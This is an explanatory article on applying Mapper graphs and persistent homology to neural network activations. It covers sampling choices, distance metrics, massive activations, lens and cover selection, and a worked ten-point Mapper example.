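# Topological data analysis and Mapper graphs of neural network activations

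## Activations, scatter maps and the shape of a point cloud

Topological data analysis is a branch of applied mathematics that describes the shape of a data set, including how many separate pieces it has, whether it has holes and whether it splits into arms. Since the 2010s, researchers have applied it to the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. The two main tools are Mapper, which turns a data set into a graph of overlapping clusters, and persistent homology, which lists the pieces and holes in the data and the range of scales over which each lasts. Both offer an alternative to the more familiar scatter map, which plots the same data in two dimensions.

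### From a network to a point cloud

A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies the list of numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), and applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result. In symbols, aₗ = φ(Wₗaₗ₋₁ + bₗ), where a₀ is the input, Wₗ and bₗ are the weights and biases that training adjusts, and φ is often the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list aₗ is the activation vector of layer l for that input, with one entry for each unit, or neuron, in the layer. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) bases its account on this kind of network because most more complicated networks can be written in its terms.

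Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same small set of weights at every position of a grid laid over the image and produce one activation vector per position. Much of the work on activations uses InceptionV1, the classifier that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2014. One of its middle layers, mixed4c, has a 14 by 14 grid, so a single photograph yields 196 activation vectors there. A layer of a language model produces one activation vector per token (a word or part of a word).

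An activation vector with 512 entries is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a page. The points from many inputs, together with a way to measure the distance between them, usually straight-line distance, form a point cloud. Two points are close together when the layer's units responded by similar amounts to the two inputs. These clouds are large. For *TopoAct*, a system for exploring activations with Mapper, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) took one randomly chosen position from each of 300,000 images. A cloud only reflects the inputs sampled, so one made without dog images can't show that a layer separates cats from dogs.

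### Scatter maps and the activation atlas

The usual way to view such a cloud is as a scatter map with one dot per activation vector. Three methods of making these maps are common.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the point cloud spreads out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and projects every point onto the plane containing both. Points that are far apart in the full space can land on top of each other, but PCA applies the same simple rule to every point.

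t-SNE works on neighbourhoods instead. For each point it converts the distances to all other points into probabilities, high for near neighbours and practically zero for distant points. It computes similar probabilities for dots scattered on a page, using a formula that gives moderately distant dots more room, and then moves the dots a little at a time until the two sets of probabilities agree as well as they can. A setting called perplexity fixes roughly how many neighbours count. UMAP has a similar aim. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, gives each link a weight, and arranges dots on the page so that linked dots attract and unlinked dots repel each other. Because both methods spend their effort on keeping neighbours together, the empty space between two distant islands on the page is hard to interpret.

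The best-known use of these maps on activations is the activation atlas, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues built for InceptionV1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They ran one million ImageNet images through the network and kept the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. They used UMAP to lay out the vectors in two dimensions, divided the layout into a grid, and averaged the activation vectors in each cell. They then used feature visualization, an optimisation procedure, to synthesise an image that would produce roughly each average. The resulting images show fur in one region, people in another, and a stretch that runs from open water through beach to rocky cliff.

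The atlas led to testable predictions. In a chart comparing the classes "grey whale" and "great white shark", the shark side included an icon that looked like a baseball, apparently because the same detector responds to red stitching and to a shark's teeth and gums. Pasting a small baseball onto a picture of a grey whale changed the network's answer to great white shark. Across ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 images, the answer changed to the intended class about two times in five. This is decent evidence that the icons correspond to something in the network, but weaker evidence for the layout, because t-SNE arranged the icons along only one axis of the comparison charts. The other axis was the difference in how strongly each activation supported the two classes.

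Carter and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the layout. It changes with the settings of the projection, and t-SNE and UMAP can give different results. A badly chosen grid can average out an important feature. Similar features appear in unrelated positions in the atlases of two layers, so readers cannot use position to track a region from one layer to the next. The path from water to cliff looks smooth on the page, but Carter and colleagues do not know how it runs in the original space. This last limitation matters most for determining whether the cloud contains a continuous path, a fork or a ring.

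### Pieces, loops and branches

Homology is the branch of topology that counts these features, and the counts are called Betti numbers. The Betti number in dimension 0 is the number of connected pieces, in dimension 1 the number of independent loops, and in dimension 2 the number of enclosed hollows, such as the inside of a balloon. For example, two separate blobs have two connected pieces, and a ring has one connected piece and one loop around its hole.

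To do the counting, a computer needs a shape made of finitely many parts. A simplicial complex is such a shape. It is built from points, edges, filled triangles, solid tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents, and every face of a part must also belong to the complex. Three points joined by three edges make a hollow triangle, which has one loop. Adding the filled triangle removes the loop. A graph is the simplest case, with only points and edges.

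A line segment and a letter Y have the same Betti numbers, 1 in dimension 0 and 0 in every higher dimension, because each is one connected piece with no holes. They are still different shapes, since removing the junction of the Y leaves three pieces and removing a point from a segment leaves at most two. Homology can't distinguish them because the arms of the Y can be shrunk into its stem without tearing, which leaves a segment, and shrinking of this kind doesn't change homology. A method that reports only homology can therefore find a ring in a cloud of activations but will miss a fork.

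Detecting a fork in a shape requires a function that gives each point of the shape a number. The Reeb graph records the result. For each value of the function, all the points with that value are collected, and each connected piece of that collection is shrunk to a single point. If the shape is an upright ring and the function is height, the graph has one point at the bottom, two at every height in between and one at the top, which join up into a loop.

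The branches of a Reeb graph depend heavily on the choice of function. Suppose a square field has two hills, with the ground falling away on every side of the pair, and the function is altitude. At low altitudes a single contour line runs around both hills, and above the pass between them there are two contour lines, one around each summit, so the Reeb graph is a Y. If the function is instead distance from the western edge, each value corresponds to one unbroken north–south line, and the Reeb graph of the same field is a plain segment. The fork in the first graph reflects two real hills, but a branch is a feature of a shape seen through a function, so anyone who reports a branch must also report the function.

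A loop in the Reeb graph is more reliable, because it reflects a hole in the shape itself. The two-hill field has no hole, so no function can produce a loop in its Reeb graph. However, a function can hide a loop. If the shape is a flat washer and the function is distance from its centre, the points at each value form one complete circle. The Reeb graph reduces each circle to a point, so the graph is a line segment. The same could happen with activations. Rathore and colleagues use the length of the activation vector as their function, and activation vectors in a ring centred on the origin would all have about the same length. The absence of a loop is therefore only weak evidence that the shape has no hole.

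### What Mapper and persistent homology take in and give out

Activations come as a finite set of points, and no two points in a finite set are connected in the topological sense. Mapper gets around this with clusters and a construction called the nerve. The nerve of a collection of overlapping sets that cover a shape has one node for each set, an edge wherever two sets overlap, a filled triangle wherever three sets share a point, and so on. If three arcs cover a circle, each overlapping the next, the nerve is a hollow triangle, which has the circle's one loop. A cover that is too coarse can lose this loop. If two long arcs cover the circle and overlap at both ends, their nerve is a single edge. Ballester and colleagues explain that the nerve is sure to match the shape when every set, and every non-empty overlap of sets, can shrink to a point. The overlap of the two long arcs can't shrink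 to a point because it is in two pieces.

Mapper takes a point cloud with a distance, a function on the points (the lens), a set of overlapping intervals covering the lens's values, and a clustering method. It clusters the points that fall within each interval and outputs the nerve of those clusters. For a noisy circle of points, with distance from the lowest point as the lens and three intervals overlapping by 30 per cent, Rathore and colleagues obtain one cluster at the bottom, two at the sides and one at the top, and these four nodes form a loop. With a single lens, the output is normally a graph, so it can show clusters and loops but no higher-dimensional features. *Cover Learning for Large-Scale Topology Representation* (2025) notes that this output converges to the Reeb graph under suitable assumptions. Using more lenses can recover higher-dimensional features. Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson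 introduced Mapper in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* (2007). They sampled 1,500 points from the surface of a doughnut, placed them in 30 dimensions with a random rotation, and recovered the correct Betti numbers of 1, 2 and 1 with two lenses.

Persistent homology needs only the point cloud and the distance. It joins points whose distance is below some scale, increases the scale, and records when each piece, loop or higher hole appears and vanishes. The output is a list of pairs, a birth scale and a death scale for each feature, often drawn as the bars of a barcode. *Barcodes* (Ghrist, 2008) describes it as a homology theory for point clouds. Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a ring at scale 0.52, the distance between neighbours, and triangles fill the ring at 1.73, so the loop's pair is (0.52, 1.73). Points along a Y would give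 one lasting piece and no lasting loop, the same as points along a segment.

Dey, Mémoli and Wang (2017) proved in *Topological Analysis of Nerves, Reeb Spaces, Mappers, and Multiscale Mappers* that when every set in a cover of a shape is connected, the cover's nerve cannot have more independent loops than the shape. Their theorem concerns continuous shapes, whereas clusters in real data only stand in for connected regions. If points sampled from a solid strip happen to be sparse in the middle, the clustering may split one region into two, and the Mapper graph will then show a loop around a hole that exists only in the sample.

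### From diabetes patients to activations

Mapper was developed partly to show branches in data. Singh and colleagues tried it on a study of 145 people with six measurements each. Earlier researchers had seen a central core in the data and two "flares" corresponding to two forms of diabetes. With an estimate of local density as the lens, the Mapper graph had the same two flares. Pearson (2013) brought Mapper to neural networks in *Visualizing clusters in artificial neural networks using Morse theory*, drawing the clusters in a network at several stages of its construction, again for a diabetes data set.

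The work that drew more attention to the combination studied weights, which are fixed once training ends, rather than activations, which depend on the input. In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) trained 100 small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and treated each 3-by-3 patch of first-layer weights as a point in nine dimensions. They kept the densest 30 per cent of the 6,400 points. Mapper produced a circle from these, and persistent homology found one lasting loop to match. The patches around the circle were edge detectors at steadily rotating angles. This is strong for a topological finding, because the two methods agree and the loop has a clear meaning. However, they found no significant circle of this kind in the first layer of fully trained networks for greyscale photographs. *Topology of Learning in Artificial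 Neural Networks* (2019) also applied both methods to weights, following them during training.

TopoAct, first posted in 2019, applied Mapper to the activations of large image classifiers and later to those of BERT, a language model. Rathore and colleagues believed it was the first tool for exploring branches and loops among activation vectors. Researchers began applying persistent homology to activations at about the same time. By 2023, the study of internal representations and activations was the largest of the four areas into which Ballester and colleagues divided the field. The area remains active, and *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) is among the more recent papers to use persistent homology.

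All of these methods return a picture whatever the data are, so anyone studying a trained network's activations needs to know which pictures to trust, and for what. t-SNE will arrange pure noise into a map, and Mapper will turn the same noise into a graph that may have branches. Singh and colleagues proposed an early test: a feature that persists over a range of resolutions is less likely to be an artefact. The test is sensible but incomplete, because the two-hill field would keep its fork at every resolution as long as the function was altitude, but would lose it if someone chose another function.

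## Choosing which activations to analyse

Mapper and persistent homology both start from a point cloud. Before running either method, a researcher chooses a layer, a set of inputs, the positions or tokens to keep from each input, and a way to measure distance. Any of these choices can add or remove a branch, a loop or a separate piece.

### Positions in an image

A convolutional layer's output for one image is a c × n × m block of numbers, where c is the number of channels and n × m is the grid of positions. Each position has an activation vector with c entries. A researcher could instead flatten the block into a single vector, which would have 100,352 entries for InceptionV1's layer mixed4a, with its 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid. Flattening preserves where in the image each response occurred, so the vectors for two photographs of the same dog can be far apart if the dog is on the left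 in one and on the right in the other. A single position's vector does not record its location, so the vectors for the dog in the two photographs can be close together.

For TopoAct, Rathore and colleagues took the activation at one random position in each image, which gave 300 points for each of 1,000 classes, or 300,000 per layer. The points had 256 dimensions at mixed3a, 480 at mixed3b and 512 at mixed4a. Every image counts once, which keeps the classes balanced, but the chosen position often falls on a patch of grass or sky. The point still carries the image's label, so a cluster of sky patches might include points labelled as aeroplanes, birds and kites even if the network never confuses them.

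Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, tried several alternatives on ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier. Their Mapper graphs used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One alternative, keeping every position, removes the randomness of sampling but makes the cloud nm times larger. TopoAct's images would yield 58.8 million points on a 14 by 14 grid. Neighbouring positions also cover overlapping parts of the same image, so a tight clump of points may come from only a few photographs. Purvine and colleagues found similar branching with all positions and with one random position per image, which suggests that one random position is often enough.

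One persistent homology analysis kept only the position whose vector had the largest norm (length) in each image, and used 1,000 test images at a time to limit computation. This selects the patch that produced the layer's strongest response. Because it discards the weak responses, it would be a poor choice for a Mapper graph that uses the norm as its lens.

They also sampled positions by image content, using a segmentation program to separate the main object in each image from the background. For foreground samples, they counted the object pixels in each position's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence that position, and kept the one or five positions with the highest counts. Counting background pixels instead gives a background sample. Classes became noticeably separate at an earlier layer with foreground sampling than with random positions. Background samples are harder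 to interpret in deep layers, where receptive fields cover much of the image and may well include the object too.

### Tokens in a text

In a transformer, the design used in BERT and today's chatbots, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens.

Keeping every token's vector suits questions about words in context, such as whether a layer separates "in June" from "in Paris". Rathore and colleagues ran 4,780 sentences through BERT and kept the 768-dimensional vector of each of the 81,857 tokens at all 12 layers. About 11,000 of these tokens, more than one in eight, were punctuation marks.

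Analysing whole texts requires one vector per text. BERT adds a classification token, CLS, to the start of every input, and a classifier built on BERT usually takes the CLS vector as its input. A cloud of CLS vectors is therefore suitable for studying how such a classifier separates texts. If the model has not been fine-tuned for classification, the CLS vector is less likely to summarise the text well.

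Most chatbots are decoder models, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and those before it. Only the last token's vector can therefore reflect the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next token. A cloud of last-token vectors shows how the model has arranged a set of prompts just before it answers them. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) built such clouds from 250 prompts each, at five layers of four language models. They tracked the clouds while training the models further on helpful responses, harmless responses or a mixture. The differences between the three kinds of training became much weaker when they pooled the last 16 tokens instead, so a finding about last tokens may not hold for the rest of the text.

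Mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text. It suits questions about overall topic, but it dilutes information that only one token carries, and a single token with an extreme vector can dominate the average.

Each point in a cloud can represent a whole prompt or a single token, and this choice determines what a loop in the cloud describes. Malhotra and colleagues used one point per prompt, so a loop in their clouds would describe how 250 prompts relate to each other. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, built a separate cloud for each question, with one point per token, so a loop describes how the tokens of that question relate. They summarised each cloud in seven numbers and used these to detect ambiguous questions. They did not pool tokens for this step, because averaging them would leave a single point with no shape, but they did pool them when computing directions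 for steering the model's answers.

A point cloud built from a single prompt has more points when the text is longer. Extra tokens tend to shorten the gaps between neighbouring points, which changes the persistence diagram even if two texts are otherwise alike. This is a concern for AmbigQA, one of the two data sets that Jiang and colleagues used, because it pairs each ambiguous question with a rewrite that supplies the missing detail. The rewrite will usually be longer, so some of the difference in topology could come from length alone.

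### Distance, centring and scaling

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance ‖x − y‖. Cosine distance is 1 − x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), which depends only on the angle between x and y. For example, if x = (1, 0), y = (10, 0) and z = (0, 1), then x is closer to z (1.41) than to y (9) by Euclidean distance. By cosine distance, x and y are at distance 0 from each other, and z is at distance 1 from both. Only Euclidean distance distinguishes a weak response from a strong one with the same pattern.

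The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance depends on whether the strength of the activations matters to the question. Rathore and colleagues used Euclidean distance for image classifiers and most of their BERT examples, and cosine distance for an example from BERT's third layer. Cosine distance works well when the lens is vector length, because the lens then separates activations by strength and the clustering groups them by pattern. However, it is not a true distance, because the path between two vectors can be shorter through a third vector than directly. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each 45-degree step has a cosine distance of 0.29, but the distance from the first vector to the last is 1. Rescaling every vector to length 1 and then using Euclidean distance gives the same nearest neighbours as cosine distance without this problem.

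Centring subtracts the cloud's mean vector from every point. It doesn't change Euclidean distances, because all the points move by the same amount, but it can greatly change cosine distances. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of 0.02. If the cloud's mean is (10, 0), centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have the maximum cosine distance of 2. Centring also changes the length of every vector, and therefore the lens.

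Scaling usually means dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation across the point cloud. This keeps the units that vary most from dominating the distances between points, but it also gives equal weight to units that barely vary and may carry mostly noise.

Raw distances are also hard to compare between clouds. For each layer, Rathore and colleagues chose a radius within which points count as neighbours, based on how far points typically are from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The radius was 1,750 at mixed4a and 260 at mixed5b. The radius also depends on how the activations are sampled. Purvine and colleagues used a similar method at one late layer of ResNet-18 and got a radius of 4.22 for random positions, 2.50 for all positions and 8.50 for the top foreground position. A radius that works for one cloud could therefore merge all the points in another or leave most of them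 isolated.

One remedy is to divide all distances by some typical distance in the cloud. Jiang and colleagues divide the lifetimes of loops by the cloud's diameter, the largest distance between any two points. This makes clouds of different sizes comparable, but the diameter depends on just two points, so one outlier can shrink the scaled lifetime of every loop.

### Very large coordinates and tokens

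Language models can produce extreme outliers called "massive activations", which Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) studied across many models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. By a definition they took from earlier work, a model has massive activations if the largest entry in its activation vectors is above 100 in magnitude and at least 1,000 times the median. These entries usually occupy a few fixed coordinates and appear on the first token, on punctuation, or on words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". Owen and colleagues found them in models from the LLaMA, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families but not in the OLMo-2 model they tested, so researchers need to check each model separately.

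These entries can dominate the distances between activation vectors. Suppose that the vectors have 4,096 coordinates and that two ordinary tokens differ by about 1 in each, so their Euclidean distance is about 64. If one token instead has an entry that differs from the other's by 1,000, the distance rises to about 1,002, and that coordinate accounts for over 99 per cent of the squared distance. Persistent homology would show this token as a separate piece long after the others had merged. In a Mapper graph with vector length as the lens and 80 equal intervals between 0 and 1,000, the ordinary tokens would fall into a few intervals, leaving most of the others empty.

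Switching to cosine distance does not solve the problem. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in the language model Qwen3-4B, the vector of the token with massive activations points in nearly the same direction whatever the input, and keeps that direction through later layers. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that in a speech-recognition model, the vectors of the start token and two later tokens in the same input were almost parallel. Under cosine distance, tokens like these would form a tight cluster that could be mistaken for a discovery but has little to do with what the tokens mean.

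Mean pooling can spread the distortion to every point. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) averaged over all tokens and got a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. This happened because one early token dominated each average, and Cárdenas Piepereit fixed it by leaving out the first token.

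Large coordinates still seemed to distort comparisons between models after that. A standard measure of similarity between two models' activations gave 0.81 to 0.82 for untrained versions of one pair of models, but only 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained versions. A measure that compares only which points are nearest neighbours gave the more sensible order, with 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a small number of very large coordinates. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only one pair of small models. If the explanation is right, large coordinates could also distort persistent homology, which uses the sizes of distances as well as their order.

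Researchers have good reason to drop massive activations from a point cloud, which they can do without changing the model. When Owen and colleagues set these activations to zero inside LLaMA-2-7B, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from about 5 to almost 9,000 on Wikipedia articles, but it stayed at about 5 when they replaced each value with an average. The model depends on these values, but they are nearly constant, so they carry little information about any particular input.

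A sensible procedure is to remove the first token and any special tokens, check the lengths and largest coordinates of the remaining vectors, and run the analysis with and without any remaining outliers. Point clouds built from each prompt's last token normally exclude the start token, but they may split by punctuation if some prompts end with a full stop and others with a word. Some Gemma-3 activations also become infinity when saved in the 16-bit format float16, because they are too large for it.

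### The choice of inputs

A gap in a cloud of activations may only reflect a gap in the inputs. If every photograph of a car was taken at noon or midnight, their activations may form two pieces that photographs taken at dusk would have joined. It also matters how many inputs there are of each kind. Rathore and colleagues required at least five points in a neighbourhood before it could seed a cluster, so a class with very few images could be discarded as noise even if the network represents it distinctly.

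Whether the network was trained on the inputs also matters. Purvine and colleagues used training images for their CIFAR-10 Mapper graphs. The network had already learned to classify these images, so its classes may look more cleanly separated than they would with new ones.

The inputs should stay fixed in comparisons over time. Malhotra and colleagues ran the same prompts through every saved version of a model, so any changes in the point clouds must come from the model, not the prompts. The results still apply only to those prompts. Rathore and colleagues likewise describe their examples as specific to the images and activation vectors they chose, and they leave open how stable the results would be under other choices.

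The choice of layer can bias results in a similar way. Jiang and colleagues guarded against this by picking the layer that worked best on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on a separate set. Someone who looks through nine layers and reports the one with the clearest fork has not tested that choice on separate data.

### What to record

Malhotra and colleagues store the random seed, model revision and software versions with the activations from each run. Ideally a researcher would also save the vectors themselves, each with its input and its position or token. To rebuild a cloud from scratch, another person needs to know:

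- the model, its exact revision, the layer and the point within the layer, since vectors taken before and after a non-linear function can differ greatly
- the list of inputs, whether they come from the training or test data, and any resizing, cropping or prompt template
- the rule for choosing positions or tokens, the random seed, and any tokens or coordinates left out
- the number format, and any pooling, centring, scaling or reduction in dimensions, in the order applied
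- the distance, and the software versions used to compute it

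## Building a Mapper graph step by step

To build a Mapper graph from a point cloud, a researcher chooses a lens, a cover of the lens's range and a clustering method. Singh and colleagues describe Mapper as a partial clustering of the data, guided by functions defined on it.

### The algorithm

Let X be a finite point cloud in a space of d dimensions, with a distance between its points. Mapper has four steps:

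1. Choose a lens f, which gives every point x in X a number f(x).
2. Cover the range of f with n intervals V₁, …, Vₙ, each overlapping the next by a proportion p of its length.
3. For each interval Vⱼ, collect the points whose lens values lie in it. This set is the preimage f⁻¹(Vⱼ). Cluster it using distances in the original d-dimensional space.
4. Draw one node for every cluster from every interval, and join two nodes with an edge if their clusters share at least one point.

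If n equally long intervals cover lens values spanning a length L, and each interval overlaps the next by a fraction p of its length, then each has length L / (n − (n − 1)p). For example, if the lens runs from 0 to 1,000, 70 intervals with 30 per cent overlap are each about 20 long and share about 6 with each neighbour.

The result keeps only the nodes and edges of the nerve of the clusters. If three clusters all share a point, the nerve contains a filled triangle, but the graph shows only three nodes joined in a ring, which can be mistaken for a real loop. This can't happen with a single lens if p is below one half, because no point then lies in more than two intervals.

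Clustering in the original space lets Mapper separate points that have the same lens value. Purvine and colleagues illustrate this with two circles, one inside the other, using five intervals and height as the lens. Height alone would place both circles on a single line. The second-lowest interval contains the bottom of the inner circle and both sides of the outer one, which clustering turns into three nodes. The five intervals produce twelve nodes in total, which form two separate loops.

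### A worked example

Ten points are enough to try the algorithm by hand. The points (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (0,3), (±1,4), (±2,5) and (±3,6) form a letter Y with a vertical stem and two sloping arms. The lens is height, the second coordinate, and the intervals are [0, 2.5], [2, 4.5] and [4, 6]. The clustering method is single linkage at distance 1.5, which puts two points in the same cluster if a chain of points within the slice connects them by steps of at most 1.5.

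| Interval | Points in the slice | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 2.5] | (0,0), (0,1), (0,2) | A: all three |
| [2, 4.5] | (0,2), (0,3), (−1,4), (1,4) | B: all four |
| [4, 6] | (±1,4), (±2,5), (±3,6) | C: the left arm; D: the right arm |

The top slice has two clusters because neighbouring points on an arm are 1.41 apart, while the closest points on different arms are 2 apart. A and B share the point (0,2), B and C share (−1,4), and B and D share (1,4). The graph therefore has four nodes and three edges, forming a Y that branches at B.

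Small changes to the settings can remove the Y shape. If the clustering distance is 2, the points (−1,4) and (1,4) join, the top slice becomes one cluster, and the graph is an unbranched path of three nodes. If the distance is 1.2, no two points on an arm can join. The bottom slice still gives one cluster, but the middle slice gives three and the top slice six, making ten nodes. Only three edges connect them, so the graph has seven separate pieces. With these intervals, the Y appears only for clustering distances from √2 up to, but not including, 2.

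The amount of overlap also affects the graph. Suppose the middle interval starts at 2.2 instead of 2. It still overlaps the bottom interval, but no data point has a height between 2.2 and 2.5, so A and B have no point in common and A becomes a separate piece. An edge requires a shared data point, so even a wide overlap may produce no edge where the data is sparse.

The final variation keeps the clustering distance at 1.5 but uses horizontal position as the lens, with intervals [−3, −0.5], [−1, 1] and [0.5, 3]. The left and right intervals each contain one arm. The middle interval contains the whole stem and the lowest point of each arm, and these six points form one cluster. The graph is again a path of three nodes, with the stem hidden inside the middle node.

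This path looks identical to the one from clustering at distance 2, but only the earlier path is wrong. Replacing the ten points with a continuous Y and comparing each Mapper graph with the Reeb graph shows the difference. For height, the Reeb graph has one point at each height up to the junction and two at each height above it, so it is a Y, and clustering at distance 2 missed the fork. For horizontal position, every point of the stem has the value 0, so the Reeb graph shrinks the stem to a single point and is a plain segment. The path is therefore correct here, and the stem is lost because of the choice of lens.

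Mapper locates the fork only approximately. The continuous Y divides at height 3, but the branching node B contains points with heights from 2 to 4. Narrower intervals would locate the fork more precisely, as long as each slice still had enough points for the clustering to work.

### Lenses for activations

A lens can show a fork only if its value changes along the arms. If two arms have the same lens values, the clustering can still separate them by distance. But if the lens is constant along an arm, as horizontal position is along the stem of the Y, the whole arm ends up in one slice and usually in one node.

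The most common lens for activations is the length of the vector, or norm, ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_d²). Rathore and colleagues and Purvine and colleagues use it. So does *Explainable Mapper*, a tool by Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues that uses language models to suggest explanations for parts of a Mapper graph. The norm orders activations from weak to strong, so a branch in the graph is a group of activations that becomes distinct as the response grows stronger or weaker. The norm is of little use when all the vectors have nearly the same length, which can happen in very high-dimensional spaces. Rathore and colleagues checked for this in InceptionV1 and found that the norms had a bell-shaped distribution with long tails and a reasonably large variance.

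The first principal component gives the lens f(x) = u₁ᵀx, where u₁ is the unit vector PCA finds in the direction of greatest variance. This lens separates points that differ along that direction, which may have little to do with a fork. The direction can also depend on a single point. In the ten-point example, the variance is 3.84 vertically and 2.80 horizontally, so the first principal component is height and Mapper finds the Y. Without the point (0,0), the variances are 2.67 and 3.11, so the first principal component is horizontal position and Mapper no longer shows the stem.

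Density lenses estimate how crowded the cloud is around each point, for example by counting the points within a fixed radius. They separate a dense core from sparse outskirts and are good at finding arms that thin out away from the core. They can't order the points along an arm of constant density. Density also depends on the choice of inputs, so adding photographs of dogs changes the lens even if the network stays the same.

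Eccentricity measures how far a point is from the rest of the data. One version uses the distance to the farthest other point, and another uses an average distance. In the ten-point example, the distance to the farthest point is lowest at the junction (4.24) and equal at all three tips (6.71), so with this lens the stem counts as a third arm extending from the junction. Eccentricity is therefore a natural choice for finding arms whose directions are unknown. However, every point on an evenly sampled circle has the same eccentricity, so a Mapper graph built with this lens doesn't show the circle's loop.

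A class score is a lens that uses labels or the network's output, such as the probability that a classifier gives to "dog". Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025), in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, used a lens of this kind to study RoBERTa-Large, a language model that they had trained to recognise offensive tweets. They computed the average vector μ₁ of the offensive training tweets and the average μ₀ of the others, and projected each test tweet onto the line between them:

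f(x) = xᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

This lens spreads the points out between the two classes, which helps in looking for a boundary. But it puts the classes towards opposite ends by design, so their separation in the graph is weak evidence that the network's activations divide naturally along class lines. It may also hide differences unrelated to the classes. For example, if the two arms of the Y are the two classes, this formula gives the horizontal lens that hid the stem.

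Researchers can also use a coordinate from a UMAP scatter map as the lens. This can separate curved groups that a single straight direction would mix together. With the norm or the principal component as the lens, two points a distance r apart have lens values that differ by at most r, so they must share at least one slice if the intervals overlap by at least r. UMAP, however, may place close neighbours so far apart that they never share a slice. The clustering can separate points that UMAP wrongly put together, but it can't join these neighbours, so the Mapper graph can inherit UMAP's false gaps.

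Rair and colleagues included two random directions among their six single-number lenses as a baseline, which is an easy and useful check. A structure that appears only with the class-based lens may result largely from that lens. This is less likely if the structure also appears with random directions.

Mapper can also use two lenses, with overlapping rectangles in place of intervals. This can reveal structure that is not visible with one lens, but it leaves fewer points to cluster in each rectangle. In their tests with two lenses, Rair and colleagues used 20 intervals per lens, which makes 400 rectangles for at most 1,292 tweets, or about three per rectangle before counting overlaps. Many rectangles will be empty, so the others will hold more tweets, but these are still small samples to cluster.

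### Choosing the intervals

More intervals give a finer graph but leave fewer points in each slice. Rair and colleagues tried different numbers of intervals on the 1,292 test tweets with unanimous labels, using a random direction as the lens. With 10 or 20 intervals, distinct regions merged. With 80 or 90, the graph broke into many small pieces and isolated nodes. They then kept 40 intervals and varied the overlap. At 10 or 20 per cent overlap, the graph was fragmented. Above 50 per cent, so many points appeared in more than one slice that the number of nodes and edges grew quickly, and fan-like shapes appeared at 80 and 90 per cent. They settled on 40 intervals with 30 per cent overlap. Because they judged the graphs by eye and the true shape of the data was unknown, these settings make the graph readable but may not be correct.

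Overlap percentages aren't always comparable between studies. For example, Rair and colleagues describe cutting the range into equal parts and then widening each by 30 per cent of its original width. Neighbouring intervals then share about 23 per cent of their final length, so this cover has p = 0.23 by the definition above.

Intervals of equal length can also produce slices with very different numbers of points. Rathore and colleagues found that some of their clusters had only a handful of activation vectors while several had thousands, with large overlaps between neighbouring clusters. The most common classes in a cluster that large may not represent it well. To address this, they suggest an adaptive cover, with shorter intervals where lens values are crowded, so that each interval contains roughly the same number of points. Yan and colleagues used a density-based cover in one of their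 studies.

The adaptive cover also has drawbacks. Its intervals must be long where points are scarce, and when the lens is the norm, those regions include the strongest activations. A fork among these activations could fall inside one long interval and not appear in the graph. Nodes in different parts of the graph also cover different ranges of the lens, so the number of nodes along a branch doesn't measure its length.

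### Clustering each slice

Mapper works with any clustering method, as Singh and colleagues point out. Methods that need the number of clusters in advance are a poor fit, though, because Mapper is supposed to find that number for each slice. Rair and colleagues found that fixing it often split uniform regions artificially.

The usual clustering algorithm is DBSCAN, which has two settings: a radius ε and a minimum number of neighbours, minPts. A core point is one with at least minPts points within distance ε, normally counting itself. DBSCAN puts core points within ε of each other in the same cluster, and adds any other point within ε of a core point. It labels the remaining points as noise, and Mapper usually leaves them out of the graph.

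With minPts = 1, DBSCAN gives the same clusters as single linkage at distance ε. Larger values can change the graph a lot. In the ten-point example with height as the lens and ε = 1.5, minPts = 3 still gives the Y, but minPts = 4 leaves only the branching node, because no point in the top or bottom slice has enough neighbours.

Discarding noise can also make a bad choice of ε look good. With ε = 1.2 and minPts = 1, the ten points gave a graph in seven pieces, a clear sign that ε was a poor choice. With the same ε and minPts = 2, they gave a tidy graph of two connected nodes, but it omitted both arms and six of the ten points. Anyone publishing a Mapper graph should therefore report the share of points missing from it.

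The elbow rule is a common way to choose ε. The analyst computes the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is usually equal to minPts, and plots these distances from smallest to largest. The curve typically rises slowly for points in dense regions and steeply for isolated points, and the analyst sets ε to the distance at the bend between the two. If the curve has no sharp bend, two people could reasonably choose different values.

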